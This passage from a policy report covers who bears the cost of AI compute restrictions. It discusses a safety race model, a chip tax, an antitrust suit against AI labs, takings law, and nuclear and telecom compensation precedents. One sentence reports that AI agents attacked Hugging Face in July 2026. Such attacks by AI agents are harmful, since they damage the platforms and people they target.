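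If α and β are both 0.5, θ must be above 1 for more expensive compute to improve safety. For example, a developer's AI starts with odds of 4 to 1 against a disaster, an 80 percent chance of safety. Compute then becomes so expensive that the developer halves its spending on both performance and safety. The odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent, if θ is 2, but fall to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent, if θ is 0.5.

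A legal minimum share for safety would not prevent the loss in the second case, because the developer still devotes the same share of its compute to safety but has less compute in total.

The value of θ is uncertain. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which larger language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates, which suggests a low value. Amodei gives a reason to expect a higher one: the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did little economic damage, but more capable agents with similar faults could do far more.

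A government could instead make compute cheaper for one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster close to zero. Because competitors can no longer keep up, the subsidised developer has little reason to rush and can devote substantial resources to safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that gained from better performance even without competitors might still pursue it.

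A smaller subsidy can do harm, because it may lead the other developer to cut corners on safety to stay in the race. If the government has to choose, helping the more productive developer is usually better when θ is high, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on that developer. At very high values of θ, giving no subsidy is better still.

Subsidizing the more cautious developer improves safety more than subsidizing its competitor if the competitor greatly underestimates how hard safety is and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two developers have similar views, the same subsidy can reduce safety.

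Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving many numerical cases, not by proving them in general. Their model also doesn't allow developers to enter or leave the race, although expensive compute could drive some of them out.

### A tax on AI chips

Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on the cost of reducing AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips developers most often use for AI, should fund safety research. A 1 percent tax on all of Nvidia's sales would raise about $4.6 billion a year at the company's late-2026 sales rate.

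The tax would leave each developer to decide whether customers or research gave up compute. Suppose a developer has $105 million to spend on chips and the government introduces a 5 percent tax. The developer buys $100 million of chips and pays $5 million in tax, which funds safety research elsewhere. Because it has fewer chips than it would have had without the tax, it then decides which of its own work to reduce.

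Some developers would probably protect capability research from cuts in compute. Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement that the company keeps compute for research even though customers would pay to use it. If so, Anthropic values that research more than the revenue it gives up, and it might respond to a tax by cutting compute for customers. A regulator that wanted the cuts to fall on research would need a rule on how developers divide their compute, such as the 70 percent minimum for customers.

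A chip tax would also charge buyers who add little to the danger. A weather service or a hospital would pay it on every chip it bought, while a minimum safety share would apply only to frontier developers. Safety researchers would pay the tax too unless the law exempted them. How much of the tax reached users would depend on how much of it sellers passed on at each stage.

A tax raises the price of compute, which in the race model makes developers' own work less safe if θ is below α/β. The research that the tax pays for then has to make up for that loss of safety. A restriction that only makes chips scarcer also makes compute more expensive, but Jones's proposal has the advantage of raising money that the government can spend on safety.

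### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California over the prospect of slower progress. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the agreement mostly took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior AI company employees about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

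The plaintiffs' case depends on showing an agreement to carry out the idea, and public support for it is not necessarily such an agreement. Amodei had seen the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

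The plaintiffs do not argue that AI should develop as fast as possible. Huamani reports that they accept a company's right to slow down on its own, and their lead lawyer warns that AI could kill everyone if private agreements govern its safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

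The subscribers allege that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. In Gan's terms, this is what customers lose when capability research gives up compute. They could be worse off even if their bills didn't rise, because they would be paying the same price for a model that would otherwise have been better.

This loss is difficult to prove because nobody can observe the models that developers would have released without a slowdown. As a hypothetical example, if a slowdown delayed a new model by three months and the improvement were worth $5 a month to the average subscriber, 50 million subscribers would lose an average of $15 each, or $750 million in total. Few people would sue over $15, so a class action may be users' only practical way to challenge such a loss in court.

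The subscribers would also gain from any reduction in risk, but so would billions of people who do not subscribe. If Congress ordered the same slowdown, each subscriber would still lose $15, but there would be no agreement between the companies to sue over.

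## When governments compensate those they restrict

If Congress ordered AI companies to slow down, anyone who lost money would have to seek compensation from the government. The claim would rest mainly on the Fifth Amendment's clause "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* describes two ways a case can begin. A government that wants a field for a road can start a condemnation and pay the owner. If it takes or restricts property without offering to pay, the owner can sue, as a chip maker that lost its Chinese market would have to do.

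The best-known reason for the rule comes from *Armstrong v. United States*, a 1960 Supreme Court case. A shipbuilder failed to finish some boats for the government and handed over the incomplete hulls and leftover materials. It had never paid one of its suppliers, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Court Expands Property For Which Government Must Pay ‘Just Compensation’*. The supplier's legal claim on those goods became worthless once the government owned them. The Court ordered compensation because the Fifth Amendment exists to "bar Government from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". An opinion in a 1999 California case, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, still called this the ultimate test.

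Armstrong explains why governments should sometimes pay, but it offers little help in deciding when, because almost every regulation costs some people more than others. Since 1978, courts have mostly weighed how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. Owners have a much stronger claim when the government takes the property itself. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court required payment for raisins that farmers had to hand over under a price-support scheme. A government that confiscated AI chips would probably owe their owners the market value.

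### Lost trade

A company that loses an export market has a much weaker claim to compensation because it keeps its goods. The leading example is the Federal Circuit's *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996). In May 1994, President Clinton banned imports of Chinese munitions because of human rights abuses in China. Customs officers detained shipments belonging to several American companies that already held import permits, and the government revoked the permits.

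The importers argued that a power to "control" arms imports did not include a power to ban them after issuing permits. The court disagreed, partly because it reads such powers broadly in foreign affairs. The claim for compensation failed because the regulations had always let officials revoke a permit without notice. The court treated making deals on the assumption that a permit would last as a commercial risk, not as property. It also quoted an 1870 opinion in which the Supreme Court observed that a new tariff, an embargo or a war can make property almost worthless without anyone supposing that the government must pay.

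This reasoning would probably apply to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also suspend or revoke export licences without notice, and chip makers have known since October 2022 that the rules for China can tighten. Nvidia's best claim would be for its unsold H20s, because it had designed them to comply with the earlier rules. But a company that designs a product to fit just under a limit has reason to expect the limit may move. Nvidia also kept the chips and could sell them elsewhere.

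Spending money on equipment doesn't necessarily create a right to compensation either. One company spent about $40 million converting a ship into a factory trawler, and Congress then cancelled its fishing permits. In 2004 the Federal Circuit refused compensation because owning a vessel did not include a right to fish in federal waters. Judges in a 2023 fishing case relied on that ruling and on the Federal Circuit's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), in which an importer had lost a contract to sell assault rifles. By the same logic, owning a chip does not include a right to export it.

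A cap on training inside the United States would be harder to defend this way, because the court in B-West relied heavily on the president's authority over foreign trade. That authority would matter much less to a limit on what a company does at home with chips it already owns. The owner would still have to show a severe loss to win compensation, though, and chips that can no longer train frontier models can earn money by running existing ones.

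Congress treated the arms importers better than the court did, exempting shipments that were already in port, in transit or in certain warehouses on the day of the announcement. The exemption cost the treasury nothing, but it let in goods that the president had wanted to keep out. A similar exemption for finished H20s would have spared Nvidia part of its loss but let the chips go to China.

The law therefore sets only a minimum for compensation. In the classic 1967 article *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, Michelman concluded that courts draw the line between paid and unpaid losses in a different place than fairness or efficiency would suggest, but that this line may be about as good as judges alone can manage. Legislatures and regulators can pay people they owe nothing, and they have sometimes done so.

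### Research reactors

Research reactors produce radiation for experiments and teaching rather than electricity, and many used highly enriched uranium (HEU) as fuel. At least 20 percent of the uranium in HEU is the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb may need as little as 25 kilograms of HEU. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) is below 20 percent and would be very difficult to use in a weapon.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) required American research reactors to switch to low-enriched uranium, but only if the federal government paid. Each year the operator has to submit a plan with a certificate that federal money is available. If there is none, the operator can report that and try again a year later. The same terms were in force in July 2026 under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU)*.

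The commission had a broad idea of what the money could cover:

- new fuel, transport, and the remaining value of a commercial operator's old fuel
- safety studies, paperwork, and guarding the old fuel until it left
- reasonable lost revenue while the reactor was shut, and the cost of refuelling more often afterwards.

The commission also waived its own fees. If opponents demanded a hearing, commission staff would defend the conversion order, so a university would not have to pay lawyers. Nvidia received nothing comparable for the restrictions on its H20 chip.

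The commission gave two main reasons for such generous terms. The law required it to impose as little regulation on research reactors as safety and security allowed, and the United States hoped that foreign operators would follow its example. Governments had agreed in 1980 that converting a reactor should cause no more than a marginal loss of performance or increase in operating costs, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). It would have been hard for the United States to ask other countries to convert on those terms while giving its own universities worse ones.

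Commercial operators would never have to convert if Congress provided no money for them. James Asselstine, one of the commissioners, wanted them to convert whether or not the government paid. There were only four, and he pointed out that the commission had never discussed whether conversion would cause them severe hardship. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, thought they should convert at their own expense if Congress paid only for universities, but that nobody should have to convert if Congress paid for no one.

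The Department of Energy was slow to provide the money. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that eight American reactors could have switched from highly enriched uranium but had not, because the department had not paid for it. Six belonged to universities, whose operators said they would convert as soon as it did. The department had given them low priority because they used little highly enriched uranium. The last of the six converted in 2009, 23 years after the rule.

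The commission also underestimated the cost. It expected all the conversions to cost $12 million to $16 million, or about half a million dollars for each of the 28 facilities the rule might affect. By 2004 the Department of Energy put the cost at $5 million to $10 million per reactor. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. A government that promises to pay the full cost takes on the risk that its estimate is wrong, and under this rule facilities kept their HEU when funding fell short.

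Foreign operators did not necessarily move faster without such a promise. The operators of 14 out of 20 foreign reactors that still used American highly enriched uranium had no plans to convert them. They generally had enough fuel left, and either could not afford to convert or did not want to pay. GAO recommended that the department consider offering them more incentives.

The obstacle to conversion was sometimes technical rather than financial. The reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Missouri need a denser low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel that developers have not finished qualifying. Officials were still discussing it in June 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026).

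### Medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a radioactive isotope, in most nuclear medicine scans. It comes from molybdenum-99, which loses half its radioactivity in less than three days, so nobody can stockpile it. A reactor irradiates small uranium plates called targets, and a processor extracts the molybdenum. Another company packs it into generators, from which radiopharmacies draw technetium for individual patients.

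For decades, most targets used to make molybdenum-99 contained highly enriched uranium. A target of the same design made with low-enriched uranium yields about a fifth as much molybdenum-99, according to the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016). Two large producers redesigned their targets and raised yields to about 80 percent of the old level, but they still had to irradiate more targets and handle more waste for the same output.

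*The Supply of Medical Radioisotopes* (Peykov and Cameron, 2013) estimated how much the switch would add to costs. The table shows these estimates alongside the study's illustrative prices for a six-day curie, the industry's unit of radioactivity.

| Price charged by | Before the switch | Increase from the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | €56 | 4–37% |
| Processor | €329 | 6–43% |
| Generator maker | €385 | 5–37% |
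| Radiopharmacy | €1,822 | 1–8% |

The study assumes that every company passes on the whole increase, so the processor, the generator maker and the radiopharmacy would each charge about €20 to €140 more. That increase is a smaller percentage of the price towards the end of the supply chain. The restriction would add less than €1 to the cost of a patient's €245 test, though it could add more for some procedures and regions.

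Such a small premium should be easy to collect from users, and official policy was that users should pay. After severe shortages in 2009 and 2010, a group of governments and companies convened by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency adopted full cost recovery, under which governments would stop subsidising reactors and prices would cover the whole cost of production. Before the shortages, a reactor received €44 of the €1,810 that a radiopharmacy charged. Covering the construction of a new reactor as well would raise the reactor's share to about €142, but would raise the radiopharmacy's price by only 5 percent.

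In practice, the money did not reach the producers. The Australian and South African producers of LEU-based molybdenum had higher costs but could not raise their prices, because hospitals could still buy the HEU-based version, which works equally well for patients. The producers told the National Academies that their position was unsustainable. The South African company, NTP, could have switched all its production to LEU in about eight days, but only about half of its production runs in 2015 used LEU targets. A charge that applies to only some sellers is hard to pass on, even when it is a tiny share of the final bill.

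The US government paid part of the producers' conversion costs. By 2016 it had given $9.4 million to the Belgian producer IRE, $4.6 million to Mallinckrodt in the Netherlands, and $24.3 million to NTP and the South African Nuclear Energy Corporation. One supplier estimated that conversion cost each company $25 million to $40 million, but the National Academies could not check this because companies kept their costs secret. If the estimate is right, the grants covered 24 to 38 percent of IRE's cost and 12 to 18 percent of Mallinckrodt's. Paying foreign companies made sense for the United States because it imported its molybdenum and wanted less HEU in circulation.

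The US government also tried to make LEU-based technetium more attractive to hospitals. From 2013, hospitals received an extra $10 through Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, for each outpatient dose made without HEU. Patients owed $2 of that as co-insurance, according to RACmonitor, and Medicare paid the other $8.

The $10 payment was several times the estimated premium of less than €1, or about $1.30 at the time. It was also meant to help pay for full cost recovery. An average dose costs around $21, according to World Nuclear News' *OECD/NEA highlights challenges facing isotope supply chain*, so the payment was almost half the cost of a dose. Hospitals still doubted that it was enough. DOTmed's *Hospitals question CMS' non-HEU moly proposal* reports that they objected to the paperwork, and that the producer Covidien warned that high demand for scarce LEU-based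 supplies could push up the price.

The payment went to hospitals, although producers had the extra production costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LEU-based dose costs $1 more to make, the sellers charge $4 more for it, and the hospital spends $2 on extra paperwork. Of the $10 payment, the hospital keeps $4, the sellers gain $3 beyond their extra cost, and the remaining $3 covers the extra production and paperwork. If the sellers cannot raise their price, the hospital keeps $8 and the sellers lose $1 on each dose. Peykov and Cameron had warned that it would be hard to ensure that money given to users reached producers.

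Uptake was disappointing, and in 2016 global demand for LEU-based molybdenum was still below what producers could supply. The Medicare payment covered only some patients, and pharmacies were still trying to persuade private insurers to offer the same $10.

A deadline probably did more than the $10 to complete the switch. In 2012 Congress passed a law banning exports of American HEU for isotope production after seven years, with a possible extension. NTP converted fully in 2017 and Curium, which had taken over Mallinckrodt's business, in 2018, both with American help, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA announces progress in Mo-99 production using LEU*. Once nearly all suppliers have the higher costs, none can undercut the others with HEU-based molybdenum.

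The premium then becomes part of the ordinary price. OECD's *Barriers to full cost recovery and policy options* found that payments to hospitals respond to higher costs, after a delay, if the costs affect all providers equally and are large enough to matter. Medicare ended the $10 payment after 2025, saying its normal rates would by then reflect the cost of LEU-based doses. According to The ICE Community, US officials had also certified that there was enough technetium made without HEU for American patients.

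| Who paid for the switch | What they paid |
|---|---|
| Producers | Conversion costs beyond the grants, and higher running costs they could not pass on |
| US government | $38.3 million in grants to foreign producers by 2016 |
| Medicare | $8 per qualifying dose, 2013–2025 |
| Patients or their other insurance | $2 per qualifying dose, 2013–2025 |
| Hospitals | Paperwork, and any extra cost above what insurers paid |

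On 1 January 2026, Medicare replaced the payment with a new one, also $10 per dose, for technetium made from American molybdenum. At least half of the molybdenum in a generator must come from the United States, according to ASNC's *CMS Finalizes Hospital Outpatient Payments for 2026*. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes radioisotope add-on payment* gives Medicare's reason, which is that foreign subsidies keep import prices too low for American producers to compete. A payment that began as compensation for a security rule became support for domestic industry. Compensation for chip makers could easily change in the same way.

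### Telephone networks

American telephone companies have twice received public money to change equipment for security reasons. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required them to enable police with a court order to tap digital networks. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment installed by 1 January 1995. If the government did not pay for a change, the law treated the old equipment as compliant until the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Companies normally had to pay for changes to newer equipment.

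The cut-off date limited public spending and gave companies a reason to buy suitable equipment from then on. Much of the money went to the manufacturers of telephone switches, for software that the telephone companies could use free of charge. Paying the manufacturers was simpler than examining each telephone company's expenses, and it avoided paying many times for the same design work.

The other programme pays small carriers to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the government considers a security risk. Many rural carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the Federal Communications Commission later put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion. The commission gave priority to carriers with no more than 2 million customers, but the money covered only about 40 percent of even their approved costs.

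Carriers that accepted the money had a year to finish the work, although many obtained extensions. Some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024 Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. Until then, the carriers bore the risk of the shortfall, whereas under the reactor rule the public bore that risk because an operator without funding could keep its highly enriched uranium.

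### What the paid cases have in common

Four factors could explain why these companies and universities received money while the arms importers and Nvidia did not. The table rates each case on these factors, though the ratings are rough, especially for political strength.

| Case | Had to change equipment in use | Weak finances | Public service | Political strength | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
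| Research reactors | Yes | Universities, yes | Yes | Moderate | Full cost, but late |
| Isotope producers | Yes | Often | Yes | Moderate | Part of the cost |
| Telephone companies, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes | High | For older equipment |
| Rural carriers | Yes | Often | Yes | High | Part at first, the rest later |
| Arms importers | No | Unclear | No | Low | None |
| Nvidia's H20 | No | No | No | High | None |

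Weak finances cannot be the whole explanation, because the large telephone companies of 1994 were profitable and the four commercial reactor operators were eligible for money without showing hardship. Political strength doesn't explain Nvidia's case. The company used its influence to win permission to sell, which was worth more to it than a partial refund would have been.

The paid groups all had to alter equipment they were already using, and the public wanted them to keep operating. A government can refuse an export licence without the seller's help, but it needs the owner's cooperation to remove highly enriched uranium from a university or a Huawei antenna from a rural tower, and it usually wants the reactor or the telephone service to survive. Payment makes the change easier to demand because it gives the owner less reason to resist. With only six cases, however, the pattern might not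 hold elsewhere. Every paid case also involved both equipment in use and a public service, so it is hard to know which matters more.

The cost of replacing an antenna is also easier to establish because it appears on an invoice, while estimating lost sales requires guessing what customers would have bought. Michelman's article treats the expense of settling claims as a legitimate reason not to pay if that expense exceeds the harm of leaving people uncompensated.

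### Frontier developers

Most compute restrictions, such as licences for training runs or limits on their size, do not require developers to change equipment. A rule that required location checks or meters on installed chips would be much more like the wiretap law. At a hypothetical $300 a chip, modifying a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $30 million, less than 1 percent of a $4 billion purchase price.

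Developers would receive little of any such payment, because many of them rent their computing power. The money would go first to data-centre owners, mostly large technology companies, and Congress could hardly justify that as relief from hardship. A cut-off date like the one in the wiretap law would be cheaper. The government could pay nothing, exempt existing chips and wait about five years, the typical life of a chip, for owners to replace them. Telephone networks change slowly, but five years is a very long time in AI, so an exemption that long could defeat the purpose of the rule.

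Public service is a stronger argument for compensation, since hospitals, schools and governments use frontier models. But it supports keeping those services running more than paying the developer's shareholders. The isotope case suggests paying for a specific change that the public needs and customers will not fund. Security against foreign intelligence services might qualify if a developer that paid for it itself would lose customers to less secure competitors. If every competitor had to meet the same standard, they could probably recover much of the cost from customers over time, as isotope producers should be able to do now.

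Making a frontier AI developer's duty depend on federal funding would be dangerous. Six university reactors kept their highly enriched uranium for up to 23 years under such a rule, and the amounts were small. A developer could train many generations of models while waiting for Congress to provide the money.

### University researchers and public compute

University researchers have weaker legal claims than developers but fit the other explanations better. Laws that start at 10^26 operations do not apply to their models, so no rule takes anything from them, but they lose when a restriction raises chip prices for everyone. They usually have small budgets, and they publish much of their work for anyone to use. They have less political influence than the large companies, but the reactor rule shows that universities can win generous terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received more than 150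 letters before it adopted the rule, and two members of Congress expected Congress to help universities pay.

Governments could compensate researchers with computing time. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computers, data and models. Companies supply part of it, including Nvidia, which pledged $30 million, $24 million of it in computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $24 million would rent 12 million chip-hours, about a sixth of the amount needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version.

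The programme is not strictly compensation, because its purpose was to narrow a gap between universities and companies that existed before most restrictions. It can still offset a loss. Suppose a university group spends $500,000 a year on 250,000 chip-hours at $2.00 each, and a restriction raises the price to $2.60. The same budget now buys about 192,000 hours. A grant of 58,000 hours would make up the difference and cost the government about $150,000 a year at the new price.

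A grant of computing hours, unlike a fixed sum of money, keeps its value to the researcher if the price of computing rises again. It also removes the need to prove what each laboratory lost, because officials can choose good projects instead. But the hours may go to groups that lost nothing, while a group whose project officials reject gets no help. If the government rents the chips from a fixed supply, it also raises the price for everyone else, including researchers outside the programme.

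California's Senate Bill 53 imposes safety duties on frontier developers and sets up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The duties took effect in January 2026, but work on CalCompute depends on funding from the legislature.

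## How countries have shared the cost of nuclear restrictions

When a country gives up a technology, governments have to negotiate who pays, because no court can make one country compensate another. They have done this with nuclear energy for more than fifty years, and many proposals for international control of AI draw on that experience.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they tested such weapons before 1967. These five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and members with the technology promise to help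 them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no prices. A country gets no payment for not building nuclear weapons, and if it wants a reactor, it usually has to buy one. Accepting inspections allows it to buy, because members may not supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material there. Its neighbours also accept the same limits, which was probably worth more to many countries than the technology.

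The IAEA also helps poorer members use nuclear technology, for example to treat cancer, and expects to have €129.1 million for this in 2026. Members pay for inspections through compulsory contributions but finance most of the aid voluntarily. In February, the G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, complained that both the regular budget and the aid fund were too small.

### Who pays for inspections

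Under a system known as safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026, or 39 percent of the IAEA's regular operating budget. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) reports that about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 checks in the field each year. The verification budget therefore comes to about €57,000 per check, including laboratory work, equipment and analysis at headquarters.

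A member's contribution to the IAEA depends mainly on the size and wealth of its economy, not on how many inspections it receives. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts from the shares that countries pay to the United Nations. The United States, the largest contributor, pays 22 percent of the UN budget but has a base rate of 25 percent at the IAEA, so most other members' rates are about 4 percent lower than at the UN. At 25 percent, the United States owes about €43 million for safeguards. Most of this pays for inspections in other countries, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its fees to the operators of the American reactors it supervises.

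An older arrangement shields poorer members from part of the safeguards cost. Of the agency's 180 members, 122 still count as "shielded". The agency has been phasing out the relief since 2006, and only the last of four groups still benefits. Members of that group pay 88 percent of their base rate, so a country with a base rate of 0.1 percent pays about €152,000 for safeguards instead of €172,000. Thirty-two "unshielded" members pay slightly more to cover the difference.

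Under the model agreement that the IAEA has used since the early 1970s, the agency and the inspected country each pay their own expenses. The government pays officials to keep national records of nuclear material, and plant operators measure the material and provide staff to accompany inspectors. The IAEA pays for any additional measurements its inspectors request, and for extraordinary expenses if it agreed to them in advance. A country that is not a member of the agency has to reimburse it for inspections. The IAEA expects to recover €1.5 million under its safeguards agreements in 2026, less than 1 percent of the verification budget.

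Members have kept these compulsory contributions low. The agency's rules called for a 3.8 percent increase in both 2026 and 2027 to cover higher prices, but members froze the budget. If prices rise as expected, the same money will buy about 7 percent less by 2027. The EU (2026) called such freezes real cuts but accepted the 2027 freeze to preserve consensus.

Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. For 2026 the agency planned €51.3 million of verification spending that its regular budget did not cover, or 23 percent of the total. Its work on nuclear security, which helps countries protect material from theft, relies on outside money for 85 percent of planned spending. Carlson and Tilemann warn that this reliance can give donors too much influence over what the agency does.

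Members often pay even their compulsory contributions late. The EU reported that members still owed €124.2 million, equal to 28 percent of a year's contributions. The United States and China together account for about 45 percent of the budget, and Carlson and Tilemann blame both for paying late. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

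The only penalty for paying late is the loss of voting rights once a member is more than two years behind. A member that always pays one year late therefore keeps its vote and in effect receives an interest-free loan. For the United States, which owes roughly €110 million each year, that loan would be worth €4.4 million at 4 percent interest. Cancelled inspections and disrupted plans could cost the agency much more.

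### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a reason to build one. To weaken that reason, the IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. The reserve became operational in October 2019, according to NucNet, and serves members whose normal supply fails because of exceptional circumstances.

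Donors gave about $150 million to set up the IAEA's low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank and run it for at least 20 years, and the IAEA uses none of its regular budget for it. The exact amounts below come mainly from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*.

| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation | $50 million |
| United States | $49.54 million |
| European Union | Up to €24.4 million |
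| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus the site and other help |
| World Nuclear Transport Institute | €10,000 |

The investor Warren Buffett provided NTI's share. NTI offered it in 2006 on condition that others gave $100 million, and they had done so by 2009, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet*. The condition gave each government a reason to contribute, because the bank might otherwise have lost its largest donor.

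Donors fund the IAEA's fuel bank as insurance. A country that uses the bank has to pay the market price for the fuel, which lets the IAEA restock. Spread over 20 years, the insurance costs donors about $7.5 million a year.

Members do not have to give up enrichment to qualify. HuffPost's *IAEA Bank of Low-Enriched Uranium Launches* says participation is voluntary. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* describes the bank as a way to dissuade countries from building their own enrichment plants, but it is hard to know whether it has dissuaded any. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank opened. It then paid for its own nuclear programme, buying reactors from South Korea for about $20 billion.

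### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea received a more generous offer. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme. In return, it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to provide the reactors and the oil.

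The United States had negotiated the deal, but its allies paid for most of the reactors. Diamond reports in *KEDO Resolves Cost-Sharing For North Korean Reactor Project* that KEDO divided the estimated $4.6 billion cost in July 1998. South Korea would pay 70 percent, or $3.2 billion, and Japan a fixed $1 billion, about 22 percent. Nobody had clearly agreed to pay the remaining $380 million. The European Union had promised 75 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States made no specific commitment to pay for the reactors and promised only to seek money for the oil.

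South Korea's contribution was partly an investment in its own industry, since its state-owned power company was the main contractor. Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* reports that North Korea was to repay the cost of the reactors over 20 years without interest. At an assumed interest rate of 7 percent, 20 equal payments totalling $4.6 billion would have been worth about $2.4 billion when the reactors were finished, so a little under half the price would have been a gift to North Korea.

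The oil was a much smaller expense, but KEDO struggled to pay for it. Based on GAO figures, the oil cost an average of $117 a tonne up to July 1999, or about $58 million a year for the promised amount. At a 1998 hearing, a U.S. senator noted that Congress had provided $38 million that year, plus $10 million that depended on contributions from other countries. KEDO already owed $47 million from earlier years. By the end of July 1998, it had delivered 218,000 of the 500,000 tonnes due by 20 October.

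North Korea complained about late oil, slow construction and continuing American sanctions, and threatened to restart its nuclear plants. In 2001 it demanded compensation for the electricity lost because of the delays, according to NTI. The construction delays also weakened the agreement, because North Korea did not have to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

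The agreement collapsed over compliance. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

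Disputes over money probably weakened the agreement, but there is little reason to think prompt payment would have saved it. The oil arrived in most years, though late, and the enrichment programme would have been a serious breach even if the reactors had been on schedule. North Korea may have started the programme because it doubted the Americans would keep their promises, or because it never intended to give up weapons. The agreement did stop plutonium production at North Korea's main nuclear site for eight years.

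South Korea paid most of the cost of KEDO's failed reactor project in North Korea. Kerr reports in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* that South Korea agreed to cover the cost of winding up the project, including subcontractors' claims, in exchange for reactor equipment outside North Korea. KEDO demanded payment from North Korea, which argued that it deserved compensation itself. South Korea had lent 1.37 trillion won, or about $1.15 billion, for reactors that were 34.5 percent complete, and North Korea has repaid none of it. According to Asia Economy, South Korea had spent another 1.88 trillion won on interest by September 2024, though much of that moved between government accounts.

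### Proposals for AI

Belfield proposes AI versions of the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would check that countries regulate frontier AI properly, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The reward for members would be permission to buy, as it is under the nuclear treaty, and they would still have to pay for the chips and their own regulators. Withholding that permission could be a powerful threat because so few companies can make the chips, but it would cost those companies sales.

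If the new agency copied the IAEA's scale of contributions, the United States and China would owe almost half of its budget. Either could then disrupt inspections of the other by paying late. A fund that held a year's budget in advance would reduce this danger. The EU supports an IAEA reserve of only one month's regular budget.

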